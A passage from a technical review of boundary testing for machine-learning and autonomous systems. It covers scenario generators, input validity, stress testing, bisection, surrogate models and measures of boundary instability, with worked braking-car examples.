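So a tester who had insisted on a generous margin would have found no collisions at all.

Ruan and colleagues then tested three simple driving programs in eight kinds of traffic situation. The programs crashed in 89.3% of ScenePilot's scenes on average, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the next best generator. ChatScene's scenes contained more moments when a crash was already unavoidable than ScenePilot's did. In scenes where another vehicle runs a red light, the collision rate was 93% when ScenePilot used both of its scores, 75% with feasibility alone and 37% with risk alone.

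The 89.3% comes from the ten most dangerous of 3,000 training episodes on each route, so it does not estimate how often the driving programs would fail under a reference distribution. The programs were also easy to make fail, since each received only four numbers about its surroundings and its own motion. In a separate test on left turns, TransFuser, which works from raw sensor data, crashed in 16% of the scenes, while the three simple programs crashed in 57% to 88%.

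Retraining provides better evidence that many of the crashes were avoidable. One driving program crashed in 85.4% of a set of test scenes from several generators. After the researchers trained it further on ScenePilot's scenes from other routes, it crashed in 7.2% of them. Extra training could not have helped in scenes where a crash was unavoidable. The 7.2% figure is probably too low, though, because the researchers evaluated several saved versions of the program and reported the best.

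Whether a test is feasible also depends on the brakes. Ruan and colleagues assume that the car can brake at no more than 3.0 m/s². At that rate, it needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s, even if it reacts instantly, while the imaginary car's brakes need only 16.4 metres on a dry road. For a car with good brakes, σ would rule out some braking tests that the car ought to pass, so a tester could miss failures in those tests.

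### Edge cases from a written description

Physical formulas cover only part of an operating region, which is usually described in a written document. Hodge and colleagues use language models to turn such a document into tests. In their system, which runs on a laptop, one model receives descriptions of the environment, the robot and its safety requirements, and writes scenarios as structured text with coordinates for every object. A second model criticises the scenarios, and the first revises them. After each simulation, an ordinary program determines whether the next scenarios should be similar or new. They should be similar if, for example, the robot succeeded in at most 45 of 50 attempts.

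The researchers tried this on a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. Its operating region allows up to ten obstacles, with sizes between 1 and 3. When they removed the description of the environment from the instructions, the model produced obstacles of size 4. Without the description of the robot, it put obstacles on the robot's starting point. The robot's failures in these impossible tests would have been meaningless.

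Even with the full description, the language model still generated some scenarios with more than ten obstacles, the limit stated in its instructions. Hodge and colleagues recommend adding a check in ordinary code, which is surely right because a program can count obstacles reliably.

Across 512 scenarios from each method, the language models' scenarios caused more failures and collisions than random ones. In 50 attempts at the worst scenario, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, the robot had 89 collisions and ran out of time 15 times. But the models' scenarios usually had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum for both, while the random scenarios had numbers spread across the range. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of cleverer layouts from the effect of a bigger task. A fairer baseline would place ten obstacles and 20 tiles at random.

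The language models' scenarios also covered less of the room than random placement did, and they often used patterns such as circles and T-junctions. Hodge and colleagues suggest using random scenarios for coverage and adding the models' scenarios to find difficult cases. This makes sense, especially since two scenarios can be worded differently and still test the same thing.

### Is the generated image still a fair test?

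Image classifiers pose a different problem because nobody has a formula for a plausible photograph. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, proposed that an input is valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the labels the classifier is supposed to use. A picture of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier. A valid input doesn't have to be realistic, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog can look strange and still clearly show a dog.

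A valid image can still be a bad test if its expected label is wrong. Most generators start with a labelled image and change it until the classifier gives a different answer, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. If the changes turn a handwritten 5 into a 6, the generator will report a failure even though the classifier's answer of 6 may be right.

Riccio and Tonella checked images from five generators with 220 human assessors and two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each validator uses a network that learns to compress and rebuild images like those in the training data, and it rejects any new image that the network rebuilds badly. Overall, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time, but some individual results were much worse.

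| Generator and images | Valid according to people | Valid according to DAIV | Valid according to SelfOracle | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 81% | 35% | 35% | 92% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 61% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 90% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Sinvad, photographs | 60% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

DeepJanus generated its house numbers in black and white. People could read most of them, but the validators rejected almost all of them because the training data were in colour. This is a serious drawback for boundary testing, where the tester wants inputs that are unfamiliar to the model but clear to a person. The validators made the opposite mistake with Sinvad's photographs, accepting images that people saw as meaningless patchworks. Neither validator checks whether the label is still correct. Sinvad's valid house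 numbers all started as a 5, but only 9% still looked like a 5 to people, so most of the apparent failures were not real.

The study used only one starting label for each kind of image and 20 photographs per generator, so the exact percentages may not hold for other classes. But a tester can't assume that a small change preserves the right answer, or that an automatic filter will catch the changes that don't.

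Later work shows how plausibility can come at the expense of variety. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a generator that produces each image from a list of numbers, w. They moved w towards the average list w̄ by a factor ψ:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the images unchanged, and smaller values make them more typical. Among images of handwritten digits that caused the classifier to change its answer, people accepted 44% at ψ = 1, 80% at 0.6 and 68% at 0.5. Variety, measured as the average visual difference between accepted images, fell from 0.194 to 0.152 and then 0.143. Two assessors judged 25 cases at each setting, so the drop from 80% to 68% is only three images and could be chance. The rise from 11 accepted images to 20 is better evidence that some movement towards the average helps. For small pictures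 of clothing, people accepted at least 92% at every fixed value of ψ, so there was little room for improvement.

A tester can change the picture, the question or both when testing models that answer questions about pictures. According to *VLTest* (2026), 86.5% of the changed images and 78.8% of the changed texts kept the expected answer before any filtering. If image and text errors were independent, about 68% of the joint changes would keep the expected answer. To check the reported failures, nine graduate students decided on the right answer before they saw the model's output, so the output couldn't influence their judgement.

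An automatic filter can apply strict standards for image quality. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model scores each generated image five times on four qualities, including realism and the clarity of the subject, and the filter rejects the image if its average on any quality is below a threshold set in advance. A separate calculation measures sharpness. These standards suit a benchmark that needs clear pictures, but for a car's camera, a sharpness filter could throw out the blurred images that a tester most needs.

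### "Severe but plausible" in banking

Bank supervisors similarly ask for stress scenarios that are "severe but plausible", such as a deep recession in which unemployment rises, house prices fall and borrowers default. The bank then calculates its losses and checks whether it would have enough capital left. These scenarios usually have no stated probability because, as Danielsson argued about financial crises, we can learn little from ordinary days about how often extreme ones will occur.

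The values in a scenario have to fit together, just as speed and sighting distance do. Unemployment of 10% and a housing boom may each have happened before, but a scenario that combines them needs an explanation of how they could occur together. This explanation serves the same purpose as the correlation in the braking car example, but it is much easier to dispute, because two economists may explain the combination differently and have no data to show who is right.

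In an article for GARP, the Global Association of Risk Professionals, the economist Cristian deRitis objects that most scenarios extend past patterns into the future. He argues that real tail events have no meaningful precedent. There had been pandemics before 2020, but none had struck an economy with global just-in-time supply chains and central banks already stretched by the previous crisis. He recommends that a firm start by listing the assumptions it depends on, for example that markets stay liquid and that computer systems work, and then ask what would happen if they were false.

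His examples don't all support the claim about precedent. He mentions that many institutions failed to anticipate the rapid rise in interest rates in 2022, despite a long history of monetary policy. The data contained precedents, but people didn't take the possibility seriously. A tester could have done better in that case by looking further into the past.

**Reverse stress testing** partly answers the objection. The analyst starts with the failure and works backwards to find what would cause it, and so doesn't have to decide at the outset which events are plausible. For example, a bank might assume it has run out of cash and ask which combination of withdrawals, losses and closed markets could have led there.

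We can do the same with the braking car. At its average speed of 15 m/s on a dry road, it stops with 36 metres to spare. We change one condition at a time and solve the stopping-distance formula for the value at which the car can no longer stop in time.

| Condition | Usual value | The car fails if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.7 | below 0.22 |
| Sighting distance | 60 m | below 23.9 m |
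| Reaction time | 0.5 s | above 2.9 s |

Rain lowers friction only to 0.4, but ice can lower it below 0.22, and the original list of conditions included only wet and dry roads. A reaction time of 2.9 seconds might mean the software has frozen or the detector keeps losing the pedestrian and starting again. Engineers can look for both in the car's logs.

This method also misses some failures because it can only vary what is in the formula. It wouldn't reveal, for example, that the car brakes for a pedestrian on a billboard. Changing one condition at a time would also miss failures that spread, which DeRitis warns about. A cyberattack may force a bank's staff to work by hand, which worries customers, who then withdraw their money.

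Scenarios still have to be plausible. DeRitis tells firms to resist making their scenarios more believable, but a team that took this literally could end up testing a car at 100 km/h with a pedestrian five metres ahead. After a reverse stress test, someone still has to judge whether each cause could happen, though judging a specific cause is easier than thinking of one. For instance, the car fails at an ordinary speed on a dry road if it first detects someone 20 metres away. This is plausible because people step out from between parked vans every day, but a test plan that always put the pedestrian in view at 60 metres would have missed it.

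## Finding where the model's behaviour changes

We calculated the braking car's boundary from a formula. A real system has no such formula, so a tester has to run it on chosen inputs and see how it behaves. One run may take a few milliseconds on a small classifier or an afternoon on a test track. The search methods differ mainly in how many runs they need and how many conditions they can vary at once.

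### Bisection

Bisection starts from one input that passes and one that fails. The tester tries the point halfway between them, keeps the half that still has a pass at one end and a failure at the other, and repeats. For example, if the car stops in time at 15 m/s on a dry road but not at 30 m/s, the tester next tries 22.5 m/s.

| Run | Speed (m/s) | Result | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
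| 1 | 22.50 | stops | 22.50 and 30.00 |
| 2 | 26.25 | fails | 22.50 and 26.25 |
| 3 | 24.38 | stops | 24.38 and 26.25 |
| 4 | 25.31 | stops | 25.31 and 26.25 |
| 5 | 25.78 | fails | 25.31 and 25.78 |
| 6 | 25.55 | fails | 25.31 and 25.55 |
| 7 | 25.43 | stops | 25.43 and 25.55 |
| 8 | 25.49 | fails | 25.43 and 25.49 |

After n runs, the original 15 m/s interval has shrunk to 15/2ⁿ m/s. It is about 0.12 m/s wide after seven runs and 0.06 m/s after eight, so eight runs locate the boundary to within 0.1 m/s. Working upwards from 15 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s would take just over 100 runs.

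The final two speeds, 25.43 and 25.49 m/s, form a **boundary pair**, which is a pair of nearly identical inputs of which the model handles only one acceptably. The same method works for a chatbot that misses an instruction on the last page of a long document. If the chatbot follows the instruction in a 1,000-word document but misses it in a 100,000-word one, ten runs locate the cutoff to within 100 words.

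Each search finds only one point on the boundary. To trace how the speed limit changes with friction, the tester could repeat the eight runs at ten levels of friction, for a total of 80. Testing ten sighting distances at each level would bring the total to 800. With six conditions, counting speed, and ten levels of each of the other five, it would be 800,000.

Bisection also needs the car's behaviour to change only once between the two starting inputs. Suppose engine vibration blurs the car's camera between 20 and 20.5 m/s, and the car fails throughout that band. The first run, at 22.5 m/s, still passes, so the search discards all lower speeds and ends at 25.5 m/s as before. It misses the band, which contains about 1.4% of dry encounters, about 60 times as many as lie above the limit it found.

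The search can also go wrong by chance. If the car failed at 22.5 m/s because of a patch of gravel, the tester would continue between 15 and 22.5 and close in on a boundary that doesn't exist. Repeating each run reduces this risk but multiplies the testing required.

### Searching tabular data

A bank's record of a customer may have 19 entries, and the tester may not know of two customers on opposite sides of a boundary. Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, automated the search with three strategies. All of them finish with bisection, but they find their starting pair in different ways:

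- **Random target** picks two records at random and continues if the model puts them in different classes.
- **Directed walk** takes one record and changes a single feature step by step until the predicted class changes.
- **Random walk** also moves step by step, but changes a randomly chosen feature each time.

Bisection needs a midpoint, which for numbers is the average. For categories, Zhu and Bayley build it by taking the differing features alternately from the two records. If two mushrooms differ in six features, the midpoint takes three from each. The search can continue until the two records differ in only one feature.

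Zhu and Bayley proved that if no two inputs are further apart than d, and each midpoint shortens the gap by at least a factor of c, then the final pair is at most d/cⁿ apart after n steps. In the car example, d = 15 and c = 2.

They tried the strategies on 48 models, 16 for each of three public datasets. They wanted to test the search on both good and bad models, so the models' accuracy ranged from 49.9% to 100%. The table gives the average share of searches that found a boundary pair, followed by the average number of model runs per pair.

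| Data | Directed walk | Random target | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine, 11 numerical features | 36%, 26 runs | 44%, 17 runs | 62%, 21 runs |
| Mushrooms, 22 categorical features | 4%, 26 runs | 25%, 6 runs | 26%, 92 runs |
| Bank customers, 19 mixed features | 26%, 19 runs | 26%, 14 runs | 63%, 16 runs |

This takes negligible time for a model that answers in milliseconds. The directed walk did badly on the mushroom data because at least two features usually have to change to turn an edible mushroom into a poisonous one.

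Random target tends to miss small regions. If one of two classes covers a share p of the inputs, two random inputs fall in different classes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 2% when p is 1%. Two of the mushroom models classified every mushroom in the training data as poisonous, and random target found no boundary in either. The random walk found some because it can step outside the data. Two of the bank models predicted that every customer would stay, and none of the strategies found a boundary in either. The tester can't tell from such a result whether the model has no boundary or the search missed it.

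The method needs no correct answers, so it shows only where the prediction changes. A tester still has to decide whether it should change there. The walks can also reach impossible combinations, which Zhu and Bayley allow on purpose, so a tester who wants only plausible inputs has to filter the results.

### Boundary pairs for a driving model

A driving model's later inputs depend on its earlier decisions, so Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched over starting states. A state consists of the car's position, heading and speed, while the track and weather stay fixed. Their program, GenBo, looks for two states at most 40 centimetres, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees apart, where the driving model keeps its lane for 12.5 seconds from one state but leaves it from the other.

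GenBo takes a state from a clean lap and changes it slightly to get a second, harder one. If the model drives safely from both, GenBo makes the pair harder up to three times by moving the car away from the centre of the lane, turning it away from the direction of the road or increasing its speed. It then applies bisection to the sequence of pairs. If it finds no boundary pair, it keeps making the last pair harder until it uses up its budget for that starting state.

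Each search starts from 40 states and runs at most 400 simulations, or about 83 minutes of simulated driving before any repeats. The driving model was Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. Over nine searches for each version, GenBo found an average of 10.7 boundary pairs for the least trained version and 5.9 for the best. A simpler evolutionary search, which at each step kept whichever state made the car drift further from the centre, found an average of 5.2 for the least trained version and 0.8 for the best. In one of GenBo's pairs, the car stayed in its lane when it started at 24 km/h but left it when it started at 27 km/h from the same position and heading.

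Near the boundary, the same simulation can end differently because small timing differences change the images that reach the model. GenBo ran each candidate pair three more times and kept it if the two states gave opposite results at least twice. The researchers then ran each stored pair ten times and counted it if the states gave opposite results at least once. This standard is lenient, so a tester who needs to locate the boundary precisely should require opposite results in more than one run.

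Biagiola and Tonella also used the pairs for training. They put an autopilot that knew the exact shape of the track into each failing state, recorded how it steered back, and added the recorded images to the original training data. They then retrained the two best versions from scratch and tested them on eight new tracks.

| Version | Success before retraining | After retraining on GenBo's pairs | After retraining on the simpler search's pairs |
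|---|---|---|---|
| Second best | 8.8% | 32.8% | 22.8% |
| Best | 18.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% |

The success rates rose by factors of 3.7 and 1.7, but both versions still failed on about two thirds of their attempts. The second-best version improved from 16% to 75% on a mirror image of the training track and stayed at zero on three other tracks. Retraining with the simpler search's pairs reduced the best version's success on one track from 56% to about 0.1%. GenBo's advantage may come partly from producing more pairs, which supply more training images.

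### Predicting the results of tests nobody has run

When test runs take a lot of time or computation, a tester can fit a **surrogate**, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of untested scenarios. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) used Gaussian process classification, which also indicates how uncertain each prediction is.

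A Gaussian process gives every scenario x a hidden score f(x). Here a high score means a collision is likely. The scores of any group of scenarios follow a joint normal distribution, and nearby scenarios have strongly correlated scores. A collision at 60 km/h therefore raises the score at 59 km/h a lot and at 45 km/h very little.

Let X be the tested scenarios, y their results and x* an untested scenario with score f*. The predicted probability of failure is

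P(failure at x*) = ∫ σ(f*) p(f* | X, y, x*) df*

where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts a score into a probability. The term p(f* | X, y, x*) is the distribution of the untested score, given the results so far. The formula takes every value the score might have, converts it into a probability and averages the probabilities according to how likely each value is.

To get the distribution of f*, we first need the scores at the tested scenarios, which nobody observes either. If **f** is the list of those scores, then

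p(f* | X, y, x*) = ∫ p(f* | X, x*, **f**) p(**f** | X, y) d**f**

This integral has no exact solution because each result is only a pass or a failure. Batsch and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces p(**f** | X, y) with a normal distribution centred on its peak.

A score known to be exactly 2 gives a failure probability of 0.88. If the score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, the probability falls to about 0.72. Far from any tested scenario, the mean returns to zero and the probability is 0.5. A prediction of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the scenario is near the boundary or that nobody has tested anything like it.

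A test is useful in both cases, so a tester can run the scenario whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, refit the surrogate and repeat. With one pass at 15 m/s and one failure at 30 m/s, the prediction is 0.5 at 22.5 m/s, so the first choice is the same as in bisection. Unlike bisection, the method works with several conditions at once.

Batsch and colleagues report that Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues used a similar adaptive search in 2018. It used Gaussian process regression, which predicts a number instead of a pass or a failure, to search the possible states of an unmanned underwater vehicle. Mullins and colleagues also defined a performance boundary for the vehicle.

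Batsch and colleagues adapted this idea to road vehicles, but they chose all their tests in advance and left adaptive selection for future work. In their simulation, a car with radar approached the end of a traffic jam on a bend. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the speed of the last car in the jam from 5 to 20 km/h, and the radar's field of view from 10 to 25 degrees.

They drew sets of 100 and 1,000 scenarios using both purely random sampling and Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into slices and spreads the tests evenly over them. The boundaries estimated with the two methods differed by up to 4.5 units with 100 runs and up to 1.25 with 1,000. These units mix km/h and degrees, so they are useful for comparing the estimates but have no physical meaning. Latin hypercube sampling did slightly better with 100 runs. Its boundary moved by at most 3.75 units when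 the researchers increased the number of runs to 1,000, compared with 4.75 for random sampling.

Agreement between two estimates doesn't prove that either is right, since both could miss the same small region. The researchers held back a tenth of each set to check the predictions, which was only ten scenarios in the smaller sets. One surrogate got all ten right and the other got nine, but ten scenarios are too few to say much about accuracy. The predictions were least certain near the ends of the tested ranges. The computation grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests need about 1,000 times as much.

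### Mixing two images

Bisection fails for photographs because averaging a photo of a car with one of a truck gives a double exposure. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) instead searched the latent space of an image generator, which consists of the lists of numbers it turns into images. Mixing two lists gives a new image with features of both originals. In the generator they used, the first part of the list mostly controls shape, the middle part texture and the last part colour.

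Their program, Mimicry, generates an image of the class under test and checks that the classifier recognises it. It then finds the class to which the classifier gives the second-highest probability and generates an image of that class too. If w₀ and w₁ are the two lists, the mixture is

w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁

with a separate weight κ for every layer. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights until the classifier gives both classes nearly the same probability. It also favours weights unlike those it has already tried. The search can use up to 15,000 predictions for each boundary image.

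To measure success, Weißl and colleagues compare the classifier's probabilities ŷ with an ideal list b, which has 0.5 for each of the two classes and zero for the rest. The boundary distance is

√( Σ (ŷ_c − b_c)² )

summed over all classes c. Probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 give a distance of 0.03, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.69. This is a distance in the classifier's output. It doesn't measure how much the image has changed or whether the classifier is wrong.

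The researchers compared Mimicry with Sinvad and DeepJanus, two of the generators that Riccio and Tonella had examined. Mimicry got closer to the boundary than the other two on all five sets of images, although its lead over Sinvad on handwritten digits could be due to chance. It was slower, taking about 80 seconds per 15,000 predictions on small images and 413 on larger photographs, while Sinvad took 3 to 8 seconds.

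About 20 people per set then marked every class they could recognise in ten images from each program.

| Images | Mimicry: people saw one of the two intended classes | Sinvad: same | Mimicry: people saw any class in the set | Sinvad: same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 88% | 63% | 97% | 79% |
| Clothing | 70% | 48% | 94% | 76% |
| House numbers | 57% | 37% | 87% | 67% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 56% | 38% | 80% | 59% |
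| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 25% | 31% | 71% | 71% |

For the ImageNet photographs, which showed ten kinds of animal, people saw one of the two intended classes only a quarter of the time. In many other cases they saw a different animal, and the classifier's uncertainty about such an image is hardly a fault. The method works well for digits, but for detailed photographs a tester would have to discard most of the images it produces.

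### Correcting the surrogate during testing

A surrogate trained on one system may make wrong predictions about another. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start with a neural network that predicts when a different agent fails, such as another version of the program under test. They then correct this surrogate with results from the agent being tested.

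Their method, IRTest, draws a situation at random from the natural distribution with probability ε. Otherwise it keeps drawing until the surrogate predicts a failure probability above a threshold, usually 0.5. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the surrogate puts 1% of natural situations above the threshold. Those situations then appear about 80 times as often in the tests as in natural use (0.2 + 0.8/0.01), and the others appear a fifth as often. IRTest retrains the surrogate on the results after every 5,000 tests.

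Yang and colleagues used three simulated tasks: three predators had to catch their prey, three agents had to reach landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged walker had to cross rough ground. The surrogate received 60 numbers about each situation in the first two tasks and 10 in the third. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the situations the surrogate rates as riskiest are the ones in which the agent fails.

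| Task | Before testing | After 150,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Reaching landmarks | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The surrogate improved in every task, but the improvement was large only in the landmark task. Even after 150,000 tests, the other two surrogates were poor at predicting where their agents fail.

For smaller budgets, IRTest keeps three ready-made surrogates and learns how much weight to give each. After 10,000 tests, this scored 0.54 on the landmark task, compared with 0.21 for retraining a single surrogate. The comparison favours the weighted version, though, because one of its three surrogates had learned from the agent under test, and the method mostly had to identify which one. A tester with a new agent wouldn't have such a surrogate.

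### Finding many failures is a different task

A search that collects failures may reveal very little about where the boundary is. A program that searches for the braking car's hardest collisions will soon concentrate on the highest speeds and the wettest roads. Even a thousand crashes at 30 m/s would not show that the wet-road limit is 19.8 m/s. The eight bisection runs produced only four crashes, but they located the dry-road limit to within 0.1 m/s.

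Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off in the predator task by changing ε. About 35% of the situations that the final surrogate flagged as risky were real failures when no tests were random, compared with about 15% when half were. But the surrogate's average precision was lowest with no random tests, at 0.127, and highest when a fifth of the tests were random, at 0.156. Without random tests, the search concentrated on failures that were easy to predict and explored other regions poorly.

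Whether to collect individual failures or map the boundary where they begin depends on what the engineers will do next. An engineer fixing a bug needs a few clear failures, while one writing a speed limit into the manual needs the boundary. Neither a set of failures nor a boundary map gives a failure rate. Estimating the rate of very rare failures requires methods such as subset simulation.

### Regions the search has missed

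No finite search of a continuous range can prove that it has found every failure region, but some results show that it has missed one. The simplest is a failure far inside the area mapped as safe. If the braking car fails at 20.3 m/s on a dry road, the boundary at 25.5 m/s can't be the only one.

To look for such results, a tester can reserve part of the budget for tests chosen without the map. A sweep from 15 to 30 m/s in steps of 0.5 needs 29 runs between the ends and is certain to hit the blurred-camera band, which is 0.5 m/s wide. A narrower band could fall between two steps. If the tester instead draws speeds from the reference distribution, each dry-road run has a 0.9856 chance of missing the band, so 207 runs give a 95% chance of hitting it (1 − 0.9856²⁰⁷ ≈ 0.95).

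A sweep becomes impractical with many inputs, and random tests can miss rare failures. Yang and colleagues note that their random tests guarantee complete coverage of the failures only if testing never ends. With ε at 0.2, about 30,000 of their 150,000 tests are random. If a failure region has a natural probability of one in 100,000 and the surrogate wrongly rates it as safe, the chance that all the random tests miss it is 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%.

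Testers can also check for missed regions by repeating the search from different starting points. Suppose 100 searches find 12 separate regions, five of them only once. The estimated chance that the next search will find a new region is the number of regions found once divided by the number of searches, which here is 5%, so the tester should probably keep going. If every region had turned up many times, another search of the same kind would be unlikely to find a new one.

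That estimate covers only the regions the method can reach. All of GenBo's starting states came from clean laps of one track, so even thousands of searches would not have revealed a failure that occurs only in fog. A method that moves differently is therefore worth trying. The random walk, for example, found boundaries in the two mushroom models where random target had found none.

### Choosing a method

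The ranges below reflect what the researchers tried, so they are not firm limits.

| Method | Inputs varied | Number and cost of runs | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | One at a time | About 10 per boundary point, so each run can be expensive | Pass or fail |
| Exploratory search (Zhu and Bayley) | 11 to 22 features | About 6 to 90 per boundary pair; suits models that answer in milliseconds | Predicted class |
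| Boundary-pair search (GenBo) | Position, heading and speed | Up to 400 simulations per search, plus repeats | Pass or fail, and control of the starting state |
| Gaussian process classification | Three | 100 to 1,000; suits slow simulations | Pass or fail |
| Latent-space search (Mimicry) | Whole images | Up to 15,000 predictions per image; suits fast classifiers | Class probabilities, and an image generator trained on similar data |
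| Surrogate corrected during testing (IRTest) | 10 to 60 numbers | 10,000 to 150,000; suits fast simulators | Pass or fail, control of the starting situation, and past results from a similar agent |

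## Measuring how abrupt and how stable the change is

Once a search has found a boundary, the tester still needs to know how abruptly behaviour changes across it, and how far it moves after a small change to the model, such as a software update, or to the wording of the input. **Boundary instability** covers both. There are several ways to measure it, and they can give conflicting results for the same system.

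### Distance to the nearest boundary

The simplest measure is the distance from an input x to the nearest input x′ that gets a different verdict:

D(x) = min ‖x − x′‖

At 15 m/s, the braking car is 10.5 m/s below its dry-road limit and 4.8 m/s below its wet-road limit. At the same speed on a dry road, it also fails if the friction coefficient drops by 0.48. The tester needs a common scale for speed and friction to say whether that drop is a smaller change than a 10.5 m/s increase in speed, and the answer depends on the scale chosen.

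The distance is also hard to measure when there are many input variables. A search may find a point on the other side of the boundary, but there could be a nearer one in a direction it didn't try, so the distance it finds is only an upper limit on the true distance. D(x) also leaves out how serious the outcome is past the boundary, which could be anything from a scratched bumper to a death.

### Change of output divided by change of input

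Programmers have long tested ordinary software at its boundaries, because that is where they make mistakes such as writing "less than" for "at most". Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, borrowed the derivative from calculus to find such places automatically. For a program P and two inputs a and b, they define the program difference quotient as

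PDQ(a, b) = d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b)

where d_out and d_in measure the distance between the outputs and between the inputs. The **program derivative** at a is this quotient when b is the input closest to a.

The tester chooses both distances. For numbers, subtraction works. For other data, Feldt and Dobslaw suggest a distance based on file compression, in which two texts are close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. Their example is a program that adds two numbers but rejects negative inputs and any input or sum of 6 or more. When they coloured a grid of inputs by the quotient, the boundaries appeared as dark lines. In a faulty version that accepted larger sums, the line for the sum limit was in the wrong place.

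*Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) introduced the term **boundary value exploration** for techniques that propose candidate boundary values in this way. A tester then compares the actual boundaries with the expected ones. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) uses the quotient to pick out input pairs likely to lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

The quotient depends heavily on the step between a and b. When the output is the braking car's impact speed, the quotient is about 7.7 over the first 1 m/s of driving speed past the dry-road limit, about 24 over the first 0.1 m/s, and about 76 over the first 0.01 m/s. Impact speed rises roughly with the square root of the excess speed, so the quotient for a small step of h m/s past the limit is about 7.6/√h, which grows without bound as h shrinks.

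With a pass-or-fail output, the quotient is even less informative. If a pass counts as 0 and a failure as 1, the quotient is 10 for any boundary pair 0.1 m/s apart and 100 for any pair 0.01 m/s apart, whatever the system. The tester therefore needs a severity score as the output and a fixed step between inputs.

The quotient also does not account for frequency. Over the first 0.1 m/s, the wet-road limit scores about 21, slightly less than the dry-road limit, although wet roads account for 92% of the car's failures. For text, the choice of distance also causes problems. A distance based on compression rates "It is safe to mix these" and "It is not safe to mix these" as nearly identical, although they have opposite meanings.

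### The share of neighbours that flip

A tester can also change an input slightly in many ways and count how often the verdict changes. If n of the N changed versions get a different verdict from the original, the flip rate is n/N.

Karr, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure of Classifier Boundaries*, studied neighbours in this way for a Bayes classifier that decides which of three viruses a read (a short piece of DNA) came from. For each virus, the classifier stores how often each DNA base follows each pair of bases. It multiplies these probabilities along the read and picks the virus that makes the read most likely. Each read has 101 positions with five possible symbols (four bases and an N for an unreadable one), so it has 101 × 4 = 404 neighbours that differ from it at a single position. A read is on the boundary if at least one neighbour gets a different label.

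Of 5,869 simulated reads, 30.5% were on the boundary, meaning they had a disagreeing neighbour. These included 64.7% of the reads the classifier got wrong and 22.8% of those it got right. The classifier was wrong about 39% of the boundary reads and 9% of the others. A disagreeing neighbour is a useful warning, but 382 of the 1,081 misclassified reads had none.

The boundary was also too convoluted for a rule as simple as "fails above 25.5 m/s" to describe. The researchers started 100 random walks on it and let each move only to neighbouring boundary points it had not visited, for up to 250 steps. All three labels appeared in 58 of the walks, and 36 walks ended at a point with no unvisited boundary points next to it.

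Karr and colleagues propose a score they call neighbour similarity. If s is the share of neighbours with the same label as the read, their definition simplifies to

NS = 1 − √(1 − √s)

The score is 1 if all the neighbours agree, 0.96 if one of the 404 disagrees and 0.46 if half do. A random sample of 20 neighbours was enough to estimate the score with a relative error of about 5%, so the tester doesn't need to run all 404.

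A wrong label can still get a high score. On DNA very different from its training data, the classifier labelled almost everything as the same virus, so neighbours usually got the same label. The count also gives every neighbour equal weight, though some changes are far more likely than others.

### A curve fitted to success rates

When the same test can end differently from one run to the next, the tester can plot the success rate against one condition x and fit an S-shaped curve:

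p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − m)))

Here m is the midpoint, where half the runs succeed, and k is the steepness. The curve's slope at the midpoint is −k/4, and success falls from 90% to 10% over a range of about 4.4/k.

A gentle success curve can be an average over many abrupt boundaries. Suppose the braking car's sighting distance varies between runs with a mean of 60 metres and a standard deviation of 6 metres, whatever speed the tester sets. On a dry road, success then falls from 90% at 23.6 m/s to 10% at 27.2 m/s, which gives a k of about 1.2. But for any one sighting distance, the car still has an exact limit, and its impact speed still rises sharply just past it.

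The fit also assumes that success only falls as x rises, so it would smooth out an isolated band of failures, such as the one caused by the blurred camera.

### How far the boundary moves

The boundary's movement is m₂ − m₁, where m₁ is the boundary before a change to the system and m₂ is the boundary after it. Suppose retraining shortens the braking car's sighting distance from 60 metres to 57. The wet-road limit drops only from 19.8 to 19.3 m/s, but the chance of failure in a wet encounter rises from 5.4% to 7.7%.

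Training involves chance, so a developer should retrain several times and report the spread in how far the limit moves. The movement also has to exceed the measurement error. If each search locates the limit to within 0.1 m/s, an apparent shift of 0.05 m/s is not evidence of a real change. An average can also hide movements in opposite directions, for example if the dry-road limit rises while the wet-road limit falls.

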